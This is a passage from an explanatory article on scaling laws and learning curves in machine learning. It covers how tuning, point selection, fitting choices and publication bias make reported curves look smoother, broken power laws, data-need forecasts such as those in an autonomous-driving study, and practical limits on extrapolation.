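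This agreement is partly expected, because if a sigmoid fits every token reasonably well, the sum of the sigmoids has to resemble the total. The match also held when all the pulses had the same shape, which is more informative because it leaves the learning times as the main source of the power law. Loss on the tokens that Wang and colleagues compared dropped at similar times in runs with different random seeds, which helps address the concern about noise.

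But a sigmoid has only one drop, so fitting one to every token cannot show that each token is learned in a single step. Wang and colleagues say they use it to find the main drop in a noisy record. A token that improves at several points, as most did in the study by Michaud and colleagues, would still get a single learning time. The two studies therefore agree more about improvements being concentrated in time than about how many steps each token takes.

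Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Wang and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic problems with ten levels of difficulty, all equally common. The model learned the levels from easiest to hardest, and the average loss fell smoothly, but it followed almost a straight line on ordinary axes rather than a power law. This fits the claim that the power law comes from how difficulty is distributed.

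In the second, they used the learning times to weight the training data, favoring text with many tokens that the model was about to learn. Validation loss then fell about 11% faster than with the original mixture, so the learning times were probably not just a by-product of curve fitting. However, the fitted floor for the training loss was higher with the new mixture, so the advantage might not last through a much longer run.

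### A product that needs only a few skills

In the main run, the model tended to learn tokens from books, papers and ordinary web pages first, and tokens from reasoning problems and code later. It also learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens that depend on nearby text before those that depend on text much further back. A company that builds a coding assistant therefore relies more on the late training steps than the total loss suggests.

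In the earlier example with numbered skills, suppose that a product's users need only skills 5, 40 and 60, each in a third of cases. The product's error stays at 100% until the model has 25,000 training examples, when it drops to 67%. It falls to 33% at 1.6 million examples and to zero at 3.6 million. Between the first two drops, the team multiplies its data by 64 and sees no change in the product's error. Over the same stretch, the average error across all skills falls from 11% to about 1.5%.

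A product that used hundreds of skills, spread widely from common to rare, would improve almost as smoothly as the average. Michaud and colleagues use this difference to explain why some tasks improve gradually with scale and others suddenly. A task improves suddenly if it depends on one skill, or on several that the model learns at about the same time. Most real products probably fall in between, because their users' requests draw on many skills but not on a representative sample of everything in the training data.

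People also show plateaus of this kind when they learn. Novikov recounts that in 1899, Bryan and Harter measured people learning telegraph code and found long periods without visible progress while the learners moved from recognizing letters to recognizing whole words and then phrases. Novikov also warns that averaging over different learners or skills can create a plateau that none of them has. If a model learns one group of skills early and another much later, the average across skills is flat in between, even though no single skill has stalled partway.

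A team can tell these cases apart by plotting each type of request separately. If one type has stopped improving, it may take a very large amount of general data to improve it. In the example, only 0.038% of general examples are relevant to skill 40, so learning it takes 1.6 million of them. A team that could identify the skill and collect relevant examples directly would need 608. Real skills overlap and are hard to identify, so the reduction would usually be smaller, but Li Auto's engineers got a similar benefit when they added examples of a rare driving maneuver instead of enlarging the whole dataset.

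## How tuning, fitting and publication make reported curves smoother

A language model's total loss curve is fairly smooth because the loss averages over many skills. Researchers make reported curves smoother still by choosing how much to tune each run, which runs to plot, which tasks to keep, which formula to fit and which studies to publish. Most of these choices are reasonable, but a product team usually lacks the resources for all of them, so its curve can look much rougher than a laboratory's even when both follow the same scaling law.

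### How hard each run is tuned

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much tuning it takes before a scaling law becomes visible. They trained language models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, drawing all the hyperparameters, including learning rate and batch size, at random for each configuration. They tried more than 800 such configurations at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest. They fitted the two-resource law to the best runs at the four smallest sizes, up to 34 million parameters, and checked its predictions on larger models.

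| Configurations per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No law visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law |
| 64 | Law visible but imprecise |
| 256 | Accurate law |

The number of configurations mattered most among the factors tested. Lowering the learning rate toward the end of training cut the squared prediction error on the largest model by 98%, and tuning separately for each combination of model size and data halved it. But a rough law was recognizable without either refinement, whereas 4 configurations were too few to show even that.

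Small models need so many tries because few configurations suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character (a form of the loss) of the best achievable result. At 134 million, 28.1% did. If a share p of configurations is good enough, the chance that at least one of M random tries is good enough is 1 − (1 − p)^M:

| Random tries | 4 million parameters | 134 million parameters |
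|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 28% |
| 4 | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | 73% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 99.5% | nearly 100% |

The larger model needs about a quarter as many tries. But 0.1 bits is a loose standard, because the best law missed the loss of the 268-million-parameter model by only about 0.0045 bits. A run that is 0.1 bits too high can still ruin a fit, which is why 64 tries gave an imprecise law even though they almost always include one run within 0.1 bits.

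How fast further tries close the gap depends on how many hyperparameters really matter. Near the best configuration, the loss rises with the square of the distance from it. If γ hyperparameters matter, the share of configurations within a distance r is proportional to r^γ, so the nearest of M random tries lies at a distance of about M^(−1/γ). Squaring this gives

gap to the best loss ∝ M^(−2/γ)

when chance differences between identical runs are negligible. With γ = 4, halving the gap takes four times as many tries, and with γ = 1 it takes only 1.4 times as many. Lourie and colleagues estimate that γ falls as models grow, eventually to about one.

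A product team with only a handful of runs can therefore get scattered results even when a laboratory's results fall on a line. Suppose the team trains the earlier classifier, which has an exponent of 0.1 and a floor of 5%, once at each dataset size with whatever settings seem reasonable. The extra errors in the third column are invented.

| Examples | Error with the best settings | Extra error from poor settings | Error the team measures |
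|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 1.0 | 26.0% |
| 20,000 | 23.7% | 3.2 | 26.9% |
| 40,000 | 22.4% | 0.5 | 22.9% |
| 80,000 | 21.2% | 2.9 | 24.1% |

The team would conclude that the first doubling hurt, the second helped a lot and the third hurt again. The law holds exactly, but each doubling improves the result by only 1.2 or 1.3 points, which is less than the typical difference between good and poor settings.

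Lourie and colleagues conclude that scaling laws hold even for models with 4 million parameters, but that poor tuning hides them, which might lead a frustrated team to decide that the laws don't apply to its work. The researchers also think better tuning is practical. Their smallest models train in under an hour on one GPU, and one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

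Their numbers probably overstate the problem for an experienced engineer. They drew learning rates from a range whose highest value was 10,000 times its lowest, so four random tries are likely to do worse than four tries based on published settings. They also studied only language models trained from scratch. Tuning also can't remove a plateau caused by wrong labels or by training data that doesn't match the goal.

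### Plotting only the best runs

A laboratory that tries many configurations usually discards most of them. The curve through the best run found at each scale is called the tuned frontier. Fitting only these runs is reasonable because the scaling law describes the lowest loss that a given model size and amount of data can reach, and a badly tuned run ends with a higher loss. But the tuned frontier shows what a team could achieve after a thorough search, and the team's next single run will probably be worse.

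Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, describe this selection unusually openly. They trained 435 small models with different shapes and settings and kept those on the frontier. Within one range of computation, some of these models did better than the general trend. The researchers suspected that more training steps had helped them, and removed them too. They then picked four configurations from the rest that closely followed the trend.

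Their final formula for loss has four constants, and they fitted it to just five runs. So much selection had made the plot tidier, so a close fit to those runs would be weak evidence for the formula. The stronger evidence is that it predicted, with an error of 0.7%, the loss of a model trained with 300 times as much computation as all five runs together.

Other groups remove points for similar reasons. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling, found studies that dropped their smallest models, ignored measurements from early in training, or left out models with too many parameters or too many passes through the data. Lourie and colleagues themselves dropped the two smallest of their eight training lengths because this substantially improved the fit. A product team may have only the kind of short runs on small datasets that these studies leave out.

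Dropping poorly tuned runs may change a fitted law less than expected. Li and colleagues got nearly the same law when they fitted their own models at all the learning rates they had tried as when they used only the best rate at each size. Using one fixed learning rate throughout changed the law dramatically. This is probably because a balanced mixture of rates worsens results by a similar amount at every size. The best rate for their 12-million-parameter models was four times the best for their billion-parameter models, so any fixed rate worsens results more at some sizes than at others.

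Uneven penalties bend the slope, and the ends of the curve matter most. Lourie and colleagues work this out for a straight line fitted to K points on logarithmic axes. If the measured log loss at scale u_j is off by a small amount, the prediction at a larger scale u* moves by that amount times

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)·(u_j − ū)/S

where ū is the average of the K scales and S is the sum of their squared distances from ū. Take four model sizes, each double the last, and a prediction for a model eight times the largest. The multipliers are then −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. If poor tuning raises the loss of the smallest model by 1%, the forecast for the large model comes out about 1.1% too low. Careless tuning at the small end, where tuning is hardest, therefore makes scaling look better than it is. A team that picks its settings on a small dataset and never changes them makes the opposite mistake: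 its penalty grows with the data, and the curve seems to flatten.

### Choosing tasks that already show progress

Laboratories that plot downstream scores rather than pretraining loss also have to choose which tasks to include, and two well-known demonstrations of predictable gains narrowed that choice in advance.

Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and, for their main result, kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 percentage points or more above chance. They wanted to measure "signal, not noise", and they chose the tasks using small models' results, so they weren't simply picking the tasks on which their forecast for the large model had worked. But the rule excludes tasks on which small models are still guessing, which are the ones where a sudden improvement could come later. Lourie, Hu and Cho examined all 46 and found that only 39% improved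 predictably.

Averaging then removed most of the remaining irregularity. The table shows how far forecasts missed the true error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, as a percentage of that rate, for three training sets of web text and other documents.

| Task | C4 | RedPajama | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 29.0% | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15.0% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
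| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 16.8% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 79.6% | 25.7% | 82.0% |
| Average of the 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.9% |

The forecast's 0.05% error is impressive but fragile. The forecast relied on six runs, and without the largest, a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the error grew to 10.6%. Gadre and colleagues report that adding tasks on which models score near chance, such as the MMLU exam, does not invalidate their results, but that forecasts for single tasks are much noisier. A company with one product needs a single-task forecast, comparable to the one for HellaSwag alone.

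OpenAI used a stricter test with GPT-4, recording its forecasts before training ended (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023, *GPT-4 Technical Report*). One set of forecasts covered HumanEval, a collection of 164 programming problems. The researchers left out the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report's chart shows the third-easiest group, for which the forecast was very accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

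OpenAI fixed its forecasts in advance and could not adjust them to fit the outcome, so this is better evidence than a curve drawn afterwards. But the chart of coding ability leaves out the problems that small models almost never solve, which are the ones where a forecast would be most useful. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's loss, which it chose because loss tends to be less noisy than other measures.

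### Fitting one curve among many

After choosing the points, researchers have to choose a formula and a method of fitting it. Papers often say little about either. Li and colleagues counted how many of the 51 papers in their survey supplied the details that someone else would need to repeat the work:

| Detail | Papers |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| Description of the training setup | 40 |
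| Definition of the formula's variables | 36 |
| Description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or saved models | 17 |

Most papers that gave the number of points behind each law used fewer than 50, and some used as few as four. A majority did not report a meaningful check of the law, such as predicting a larger model's performance.

The missing details can change the result. Li and colleagues refitted three sets of runs, varying one decision at a time. In one test, they estimated the best ratio of training tokens to parameters, which earlier work puts at around 20. The estimate largely reflected the range of ratios they included. For large budgets, it was below 18 when they kept only runs with ratios of 18 or less, and above 22 when they kept only runs with ratios of 22 or more.

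Fitting programs start from a guess and improve it step by step, so the starting guess can also change the result. On data recovered from a chart in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a fit that started from the paper's published constants produced almost the same law. A search over thousands of starting points found a different law that fitted the data better. A researcher who starts from a famous result can therefore seem to confirm it.

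Even a perfect search for the best fit would leave some ambiguity, which a chart with one smooth curve doesn't show. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for alternative laws that matched each of four sets of real training runs at least as well as the law from the standard method. They extended these curves to 300 times the computation of the largest run. Depending on the dataset, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach the same loss. Part of this spread came from the standard method's failure to find the best fit. But on artificial data, two laws whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75.

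Lourie and colleagues found the same limit with their well-tuned small models. Their law predicted the performance of models up to eight times larger than any it was fitted to. They then fitted separate laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The laws made similar predictions near the data but diverged at larger sizes, mostly because their estimated error floors were very different. At a large enough scale, a forecast depends almost entirely on the floor, which is hard to estimate from small models.

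The assumed floor of the fitted curves changed the forecast in a comparison of two transformer designs. Transformers contain normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range and can go before each main block (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). Lourie and colleagues tuned both designs at 4 million and 34 million parameters and tested them at 134 million. Pre-norm was better over the sizes they trained. The fitted curves predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake it if each design had its own floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if they shared one. They chose pre-norm because it performed better where they had data and was easier to tune. Most developers had already made the same choice after years of larger experiments.

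### A straight line with the wrong slope

A scaling curve that looks clean can still be badly wrong. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows with computation as C^0.73. Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which introduced the Chinchilla model, put the exponent at about 0.5. With 100 times the computation, the best model would be 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as much data under the 2020 law, while model size and data would each grow 10 times under the later one. The 2020 law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, which ended up too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

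*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* traces the source of the difference by correcting the 2020 method one step at a time. Porian and colleagues trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters on two datasets. The table gives their results on one of them, RefinedWeb. R² is the share of the variation that the fitted line explains, so a value of 1 is a perfect fit.

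| Method | Exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Also lower the learning rate during each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tune settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warmup | 0.497 | 0.997 |

The first row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 to account for their batch size. Each correction mainly concerns small models. Leaving out the last layer misses about 10% of the computation in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest. The 2020 warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises gradually, lasted longer than the entire best training run for some small models. The fixed batch size left small models with only a few hundred training steps. The Chinchilla researchers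 had blamed the way the learning rate fell during training, but correcting this made little difference.

At every step the line explained more than 99% of the variation, so a reader could not have told the wrong exponent from the right one from the fit alone. The 95% confidence interval in the first row, 0.82 to 0.85, is also far from 0.5. It accounts for chance variation between runs but not for an error that affects all the small models in the same direction.

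Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the change to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which represent the individual tokens and make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study at small model sizes and left out the same parameters, they got exponents close to those Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020. In the table above, counting explains a bit over a third of the change and tuning explains most of the rest, so the two accounts overlap but differ on the proportions.

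Lourie and colleagues, by contrast, found that six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. They judged how well a law predicts the loss, whereas the earlier dispute was about how to divide a budget between model size and data. Near the best division, a somewhat larger or smaller model has almost the same loss, so a law that predicts loss well can still give a poor estimate of the best size.

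### Which studies appear

Selective publication can also make reported curves smoother, though its effect is harder to measure than that of tuning or fitting. Researchers who find scattered points instead of a clean scaling law may assume they made a mistake and move on without publishing. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in scaling research, so its effect on published curves is inferred from other fields and from researchers' incentives.

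There is strong evidence from other fields that published results skew positive. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluid flow. Of these, 93% reported that the new method beat standard ones, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak comparison. The paper also cites evidence from psychology, where some journals agree to publish a study before anyone knows the result. Of the studies accepted this way, 44% had positive results, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Some of this large difference may come from the kind of question researchers submit for early acceptance.

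In medical prediction, selection seems to have reversed a learning curve. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, examined published models that detect brain disorders from scans or speech. Studies with fewer patients reported higher accuracy, although more data should raise accuracy or at least not lower it. Saidi and colleagues argue that this happened because small studies overfit their test data more easily and because their results vary more by chance, so more of them come out impressively high and get published.

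They wrote this down as a formula. The accuracy that a team measures with n patients is

accuracy = A + α·n^β + noise

with α and β negative, so that true accuracy rises toward a limit A. The noise has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n, and its average is above zero by another amount proportional to 1/√n, which represents overfitting. Readers see a result only if it exceeds some threshold. Working backwards from the published results, Saidi and colleagues estimated the limit for three disorders and compared it with a large study:

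| Disorder, from brain scans | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Accuracy in a large study |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84% to 96%) | 91% |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70% to 81%) | 80% |
| Autism | 87% (80% to 93%) | 75% |

The correction worked for the first two and failed for autism, where the large study's result fell below the whole interval, so it is a rough guide to the size of the bias. It also doesn't carry over directly to scaling laws. Each medical paper contributes one point, and journals favor high points, whereas a scaling paper contributes a whole curve, and the preference is probably for a straight one.

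Some plateaus and irregular curves do get published. Ardalani and colleagues reported a plateau, and two large collections of irregular curves appeared in 2025. Companies probably leave out more of these results, since their papers mostly cover systems already in use.

Engineers' stories are selective too, but they favor failures. A team that spent six months labeling data for no gain will remember it, ask colleagues for advice and perhaps write about it, while a team whose error fell as expected has little to tell anyone. Nobody seems to have measured this effect either, but it doesn't have to be strong to matter. In LCDB 1.1, about 15% of the learning curves on the most carefully curated datasets were irregular. If engineers were five times as likely to talk about an irregular curve as a regular one, 47% of the curves they talked about would be irregular. A newcomer who listened to them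 would think that scaling fails about half the time, but might think from reading only papers that it hardly ever fails.

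## How far a learning curve can be extrapolated

Teams fit learning curves mainly to decide what to buy next. They want to predict what their error would be with ten times the data, or how much data they would need to reach a target error. Both predictions require extrapolating beyond the measured points, where curves that fit those points equally well can differ widely.

### Two curves through the same points

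Take two formulas for an error rate, with x measured in multiples of the smallest training set:

f(x) = 0.5·x^(−0.1)

g(x) = 0.2 + 0.3·x^(−0.207)

| Data (x) | f, with no floor | g, with a floor of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.397 | 0.386 |
| 100 | 0.315 | 0.316 |
| 1,000 | 0.251 | 0.272 |
| 10,000 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.126 | 0.217 |

A team whose data ends at x = 100 can measure only the first three rows. The largest difference in those rows is 0.011, less than one standard error on a test set of 1,000 cases, but at x = 1,000,000 the forecasts are 13% and 22%.

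The amounts of data needed differ even more. An error of 0.25 requires x to be about 1,000 under the first formula and 5,700 under the second. An error of 0.22 requires 3,700 under the first and 480,000 under the second. An error of 0.20 requires 9,500 under the first and is impossible under the second.

The forecast therefore depends on the unknown floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a wrong floor also distorts the exponent. If g is the true curve, a team that assumes no floor will estimate an exponent of 0.1 instead of 0.207, and its fit will still look good. Lourie and colleagues warn more generally that extrapolating the loss of small language models compounds small errors.

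Even a team that knows the floor has to estimate the exponent. If its estimate is off by 0.02, its forecast of the reducible error is off by about 5% at ten times the data and 15% at a thousand times. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the effect of uncertainty about the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the data.

With more precise measurement, such as 10,000 test cases and several repeated runs, the team could probably tell f from g at x = 10. A floor of 0.1 would be harder to rule out, because its curve would lie closer to f.

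### Broken power laws

Both curves above keep one shape throughout, but many measured curves change slope partway. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for such curves. With one change of slope, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·[1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁·f)

The constant a is the error floor, and b sets the overall size of the reducible error. A break is a change of slope on logarithmic axes, and d is the amount of data at which it occurs. The reducible error falls with exponent c₀ far below d, where the bracket is almost 1, and with exponent c₀ + c₁ far above d. If c₀ + c₁ is negative, the error rises after the break. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and each further break adds another bracket.

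Suppose a break at 10,000 examples raises the exponent by 0.4. The table shows how far the reducible error then falls below the level extrapolated from the old slope.

| Examples | Sharp break (f = 0.1) | Gradual break (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00% | 4% |
| 5,000 | 0.004% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 24% |
| 20,000 | 24% | 36% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 62% |

A team with 5,000 examples might notice the gradual break, but to notice the sharp one it would have to measure the error to within a few thousandths of a percent, which no realistic experiment can do.

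Caballero and colleagues found this limit in a small Transformer that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its learning curve has a sharp break at about 415 training examples. They averaged more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size, but could extrapolate the curve correctly only when they included sizes of at least 720. In a simulation without noise, they still needed sizes up to about 415. They conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies well beyond the data. The sudden improvements in grokking and arithmetic are breaks of this kind.

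The formula extrapolates better when the data already includes part of a break. Compared with four simpler formulas, it gave the most accurate extrapolation on 69% of 72 image tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks.

A formula that predicts best most often can still have a high average error. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the broken power law with an older formula that allows a slow start but no other change of direction. On the image tasks, both had a typical error of about 4%. On 192 curves from language models, the broken power law's typical error was 10%, against 4% for the older formula. On 16 curves in which the error rises for a while before falling again, the broken power law did better, with 5% against 9%. The broken power law's extra constants help when a curve really bends, but they can also fit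 bends that are only noise.

Lee and colleagues then tried to forecast a range instead of a single curve. A flat stretch could mean that the curve has reached its floor or that a drop is still to come, and a single fitted curve does not show this ambiguity. They trained a network on 1.6 million artificial learning curves, some with breaks, to continue a partly observed curve and estimate the uncertainty of its forecast. The network had the lowest average error on most of the collections of curves they tested. But they left out training examples in which a falling curve later breaks without warning, because almost anything could follow and the ranges would be too wide to use. The network's ranges therefore assume that a falling curve will keep its current trend.

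### Forecasts for 8,192 hours of driving

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested such forecasts on the kind of data a company buys. Using NVIDIA's recordings from more than ten countries, they built ten training sets, doubling in size from 16 hours to 8,192 hours. Their model takes an image from a front camera, the car's current motion and an instruction such as "turn", and predicts the car's path for the next three seconds. They measured the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions after three seconds, on recordings from separate areas.

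They compared four formulas, where y is the error and x is the number of hours:

| Name | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | y = β·x^(−c) | power law without a floor |
| M2 | y = E + β·x^(−c) | power law with a floor |
| M3 | y = β·(1/x + γ)^c | power law that gradually levels off |
| M4 | y = E + β·x^(−c)·(y₀ − y)^α | slow start from the untrained error y₀, then a power law with a floor |

To choose among the formulas, they fitted each one to the six smallest datasets, up to 512 hours, and checked its predictions at 1,024 and 2,048 hours. M2 did best for driving overall, lane keeping and lane changes, and M3 did best for turns. They then refitted the best formulas on all data up to 2,048 hours and used them to calculate how many hours of data it would take to match the errors measured at 4,096 and 8,192 hours.

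| Maneuver | Error to match | Hours predicted | Hours actually used |
|---|---|---|---|
| All driving | 0.936 m | 2,593 | 4,096 |
| All driving | 0.912 m | 4,793 | 8,192 |
| Lane keeping | 0.903 m | 2,609 | 4,096 |
| Lane keeping | 0.880 m | 4,931 | 8,192 |
| Lane changes | 1.583 m | 2,879 | 4,096 |
| Lane changes | 1.543 m | 10,000 | 8,192 |
| Turns | 1.793 m | 1,961 | 4,096 |
| Turns | 1.731 m | 2,789 | 8,192 |

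Naumann and colleagues call the formulas slightly optimistic, but the errors are large when measured in hours. A team that planned for 4,793 hours would have needed 71% more, and for turns it would have needed almost three times its estimate. M3 predicted the next two datasets best but was unreliable on the two after those. Its first forecast for turns, 1,961 hours, is smaller than the largest dataset in the fit, which suggests that the curve was already too low at that size. A plot of the differences between the curve and the measurements would probably have shown this.

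The researchers then fitted M2 to all ten datasets and projected how much more data the model would need for further gains. The last column below gives a rough alternative projection from a power law without a floor, drawn through the two largest datasets.

| Reduction in error | Extra hours, with the fitted floor | Extra hours, with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 | about 2,500 |
| 3% | about 29,000 | about 10,000 |
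| 5% | about 273,000 | about 24,000 |

The fitted floor is about 93% of the error at 8,192 hours, so under M2 no amount of data could reduce the error by more than about 7%. This is why the data required rises so steeply between a 3% and a 5% reduction. If the true floor is lower, the 5% reduction could take far less data. If the formula is still too optimistic, all of the M2 estimates are too low. The 1% projection is the safest because it depends least on the floor.

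All these projections also assume that the model stays the same. With an image network about twice as large, Naumann and colleagues matched the 8,192-hour error using about 3,000 hours of data. The training schedule may have affected the curve too, because they made 20 passes through the smallest dataset and 2 through the largest.

Driving performance in a simulator followed a different curve from path error, so even a perfect forecast of path error would not have predicted its plateau. On two highway routes, the average distance between failures stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at about one kilometer. Changing the training images and enlarging the part of the model that plans the path did not help.

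### Estimating how much data to collect

Because learning curves are shallow, a small error in the forecast causes a large error in the estimate of how much data is needed. With an error floor of 5% and an exponent of 0.1, doubling the data lowers an error rate of 25% only to 23.7%. A forecast that is 1.3 points too low therefore cuts the estimated data need roughly in half.

In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on seven combinations of dataset and task in image classification, object detection and image segmentation. On ImageNet, their model needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. They fitted four formulas to results from up to 600,000 images. The formulas predicted accuracy to within 1% to 6%, but their estimates of the number of images needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000.

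The formula that predicts accuracy best can also give the worst estimate of how much data is needed. With only 10% of ImageNet, a formula based on the arctangent predicted accuracy with a typical error of 3 points, compared with 24 for the power law. But its estimate of the data needed to reach the 67% target was about 4.5 million images, five times the true number. The curve probably flattened too close to the target, where a tiny change in accuracy corresponds to millions of images.

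Most of the formulas underestimated how much data was needed. Mahmood and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to collect data in up to five rounds, refitting the curve after each. The other is to aim for a higher score than the product needs. They chose the size of this safety margin using CIFAR10, which they already had in full, by raising the target until the procedure always collected enough data. They then applied the same margin to other datasets. The table shows the results for the power law on ImageNet, starting from 10% of the images. Each figure is the lowest ratio of data collected to data required across all target scores.

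| Method | One round | Three rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety margin | 43% | 77% | 85% |
| With safety margin | 116% | 110% | 107% |

The margin is risky in a single round. On one segmentation task, it raised the estimate from 58% of the true need to about 25 times the true need. When only one round is possible, Mahmood and colleagues suggest fitting eight formulas and using the smallest and largest estimates as a range. For image classification, the range contained the true need more than 80% of the time. For 3D object detection, it did so 83% to 91% of the time, but its upper end was 27 to 41 times the true need.

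These tests cover at most a tenfold increase in data. Mahmood and colleagues also simulated data collection by interpolating between dataset sizes they had already measured, so real collection would be noisier.

### Learning to forecast from other runs

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network, rather than fitting a formula, to predict how a language model's test scores will change during training. The network's inputs are the scores from the first part of a run and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 words of validation text. It learned from 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each scored on 66 multiple-choice and similar tasks.

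In the tests, the network predicted the last 80% of a run from the first 20%, with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. A logistic law, which turns loss into a score with an S-shaped curve, had an average error of 3.56 points even when given the true future loss. The network also picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic law. About nine tenths of the improvement came from learning from past scores instead of using a fixed formula, and the rest came from the word-level probabilities.

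The tests included new random seeds, a new training dataset and models from unfamiliar families with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. On the unfamiliar families, the logistic and broken power laws made errors about four times as large as on new seeds. The network's prediction intervals were nearly accurate, with 77.6% of the results falling inside intervals that should have contained 80%. The network was much less useful on some tasks, such as the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, where its error was 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for always guessing the task's average score.

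Hu and colleagues forecast training curves rather than learning curves. Their network extends a run's curve to five times its observed length, so it needs the first fifth of a large run to predict the rest. The forecast can help a company decide whether to stop a run, but a company that has trained only small models cannot use it to decide whether to start a large one.

### Choosing sizes, distance and range

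A power law with a floor has three constants, so it can usually pass through any three points on a normal-looking learning curve. A broken power law with one break has six constants. A team therefore needs more dataset sizes than constants, and it should leave the largest one or two sizes out of the first fit to test its predictions. Seven sizes, each double the last, cover a 64-fold range. If training time is proportional to data, all seven runs together take less than twice as long as the largest alone. Repeating the smaller runs with different seeds adds little time and measures how much results vary by chance.

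The spread of training-set sizes matters as well as their number. Didyk, Yarish and colleagues (2023), in *Strategies and Impact of Learning Curve Estimation for CNN-Based Image Classification*, found that two widely spaced sizes helped them choose the best of several image models, and that further sizes added little. They only needed to rank the models and used a formula without an error floor, so two sizes are too few for forecasting the error itself. Ranking from a single size can fail, as it did on their plant photographs, where the model that did best with 1,800 images came fifth with 90,000.

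How far a team can extrapolate depends on what it is forecasting. For language-model loss, careful fits have been accurate up to about ten times the size of the largest model they included. *Predictable Scale* (2025) reports an error of 0.47% for a model with 25.1 billion parameters, more than ten times larger than any in its fit. Accuracy depended on the formula. The new one had an average error of 0.50% across the test runs, compared with 2.68% for the standard two-resource law. *Skaling* (2026) reduced the error on expensive runs by a similar factor with a different formula.

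Task scores are harder to extrapolate. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy to within 3 points on average at up to 6.7 times the computation, but its fits left out models that scored close to chance. In the driving study, forecasts of the required hours were off by about 40% when they extended only two to four times beyond the data.

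A reasonable rule is to trust a tested loss forecast up to about ten times the size of the largest run, and a forecast of task scores or product error up to two to four times, with money in reserve for twice the estimated data. Forecasts beyond those ranges are only scenarios. Caballero and colleagues show an accurate forecast at more than 100,000 times the fitted scale, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often such forecasts fail.

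The range should be in examples, hours or money, because a narrow range of errors can correspond to a wide range of any of these. To build it, a team can fit several formulas, including one with no floor, and repeat the fits with different seeds left out. It should keep every curve that fits about as well as the best one. Mlodozeniec and Frei's algorithm searches for those curves systematically. It divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates the best fit that each box could contain. It discards boxes that cannot contain a good enough fit and splits the others until it has limits on every forecast that the good fits allow. On four sets of real runs, the usual search had stopped at a fitting error 2% to 180% above the lowest possible.

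For the driving model, a reasonable forecast would be that reducing the error by 3% would take roughly 10,000 to 30,000 more hours with the current network, and possibly more, because earlier forecasts were too low. The forecast should include the assumption that the curve does not break. The company could then collect the first 10,000 hours, measure the error and refit the curve before paying for the rest.

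## What plateaus in practice imply for forecasts of AI capability

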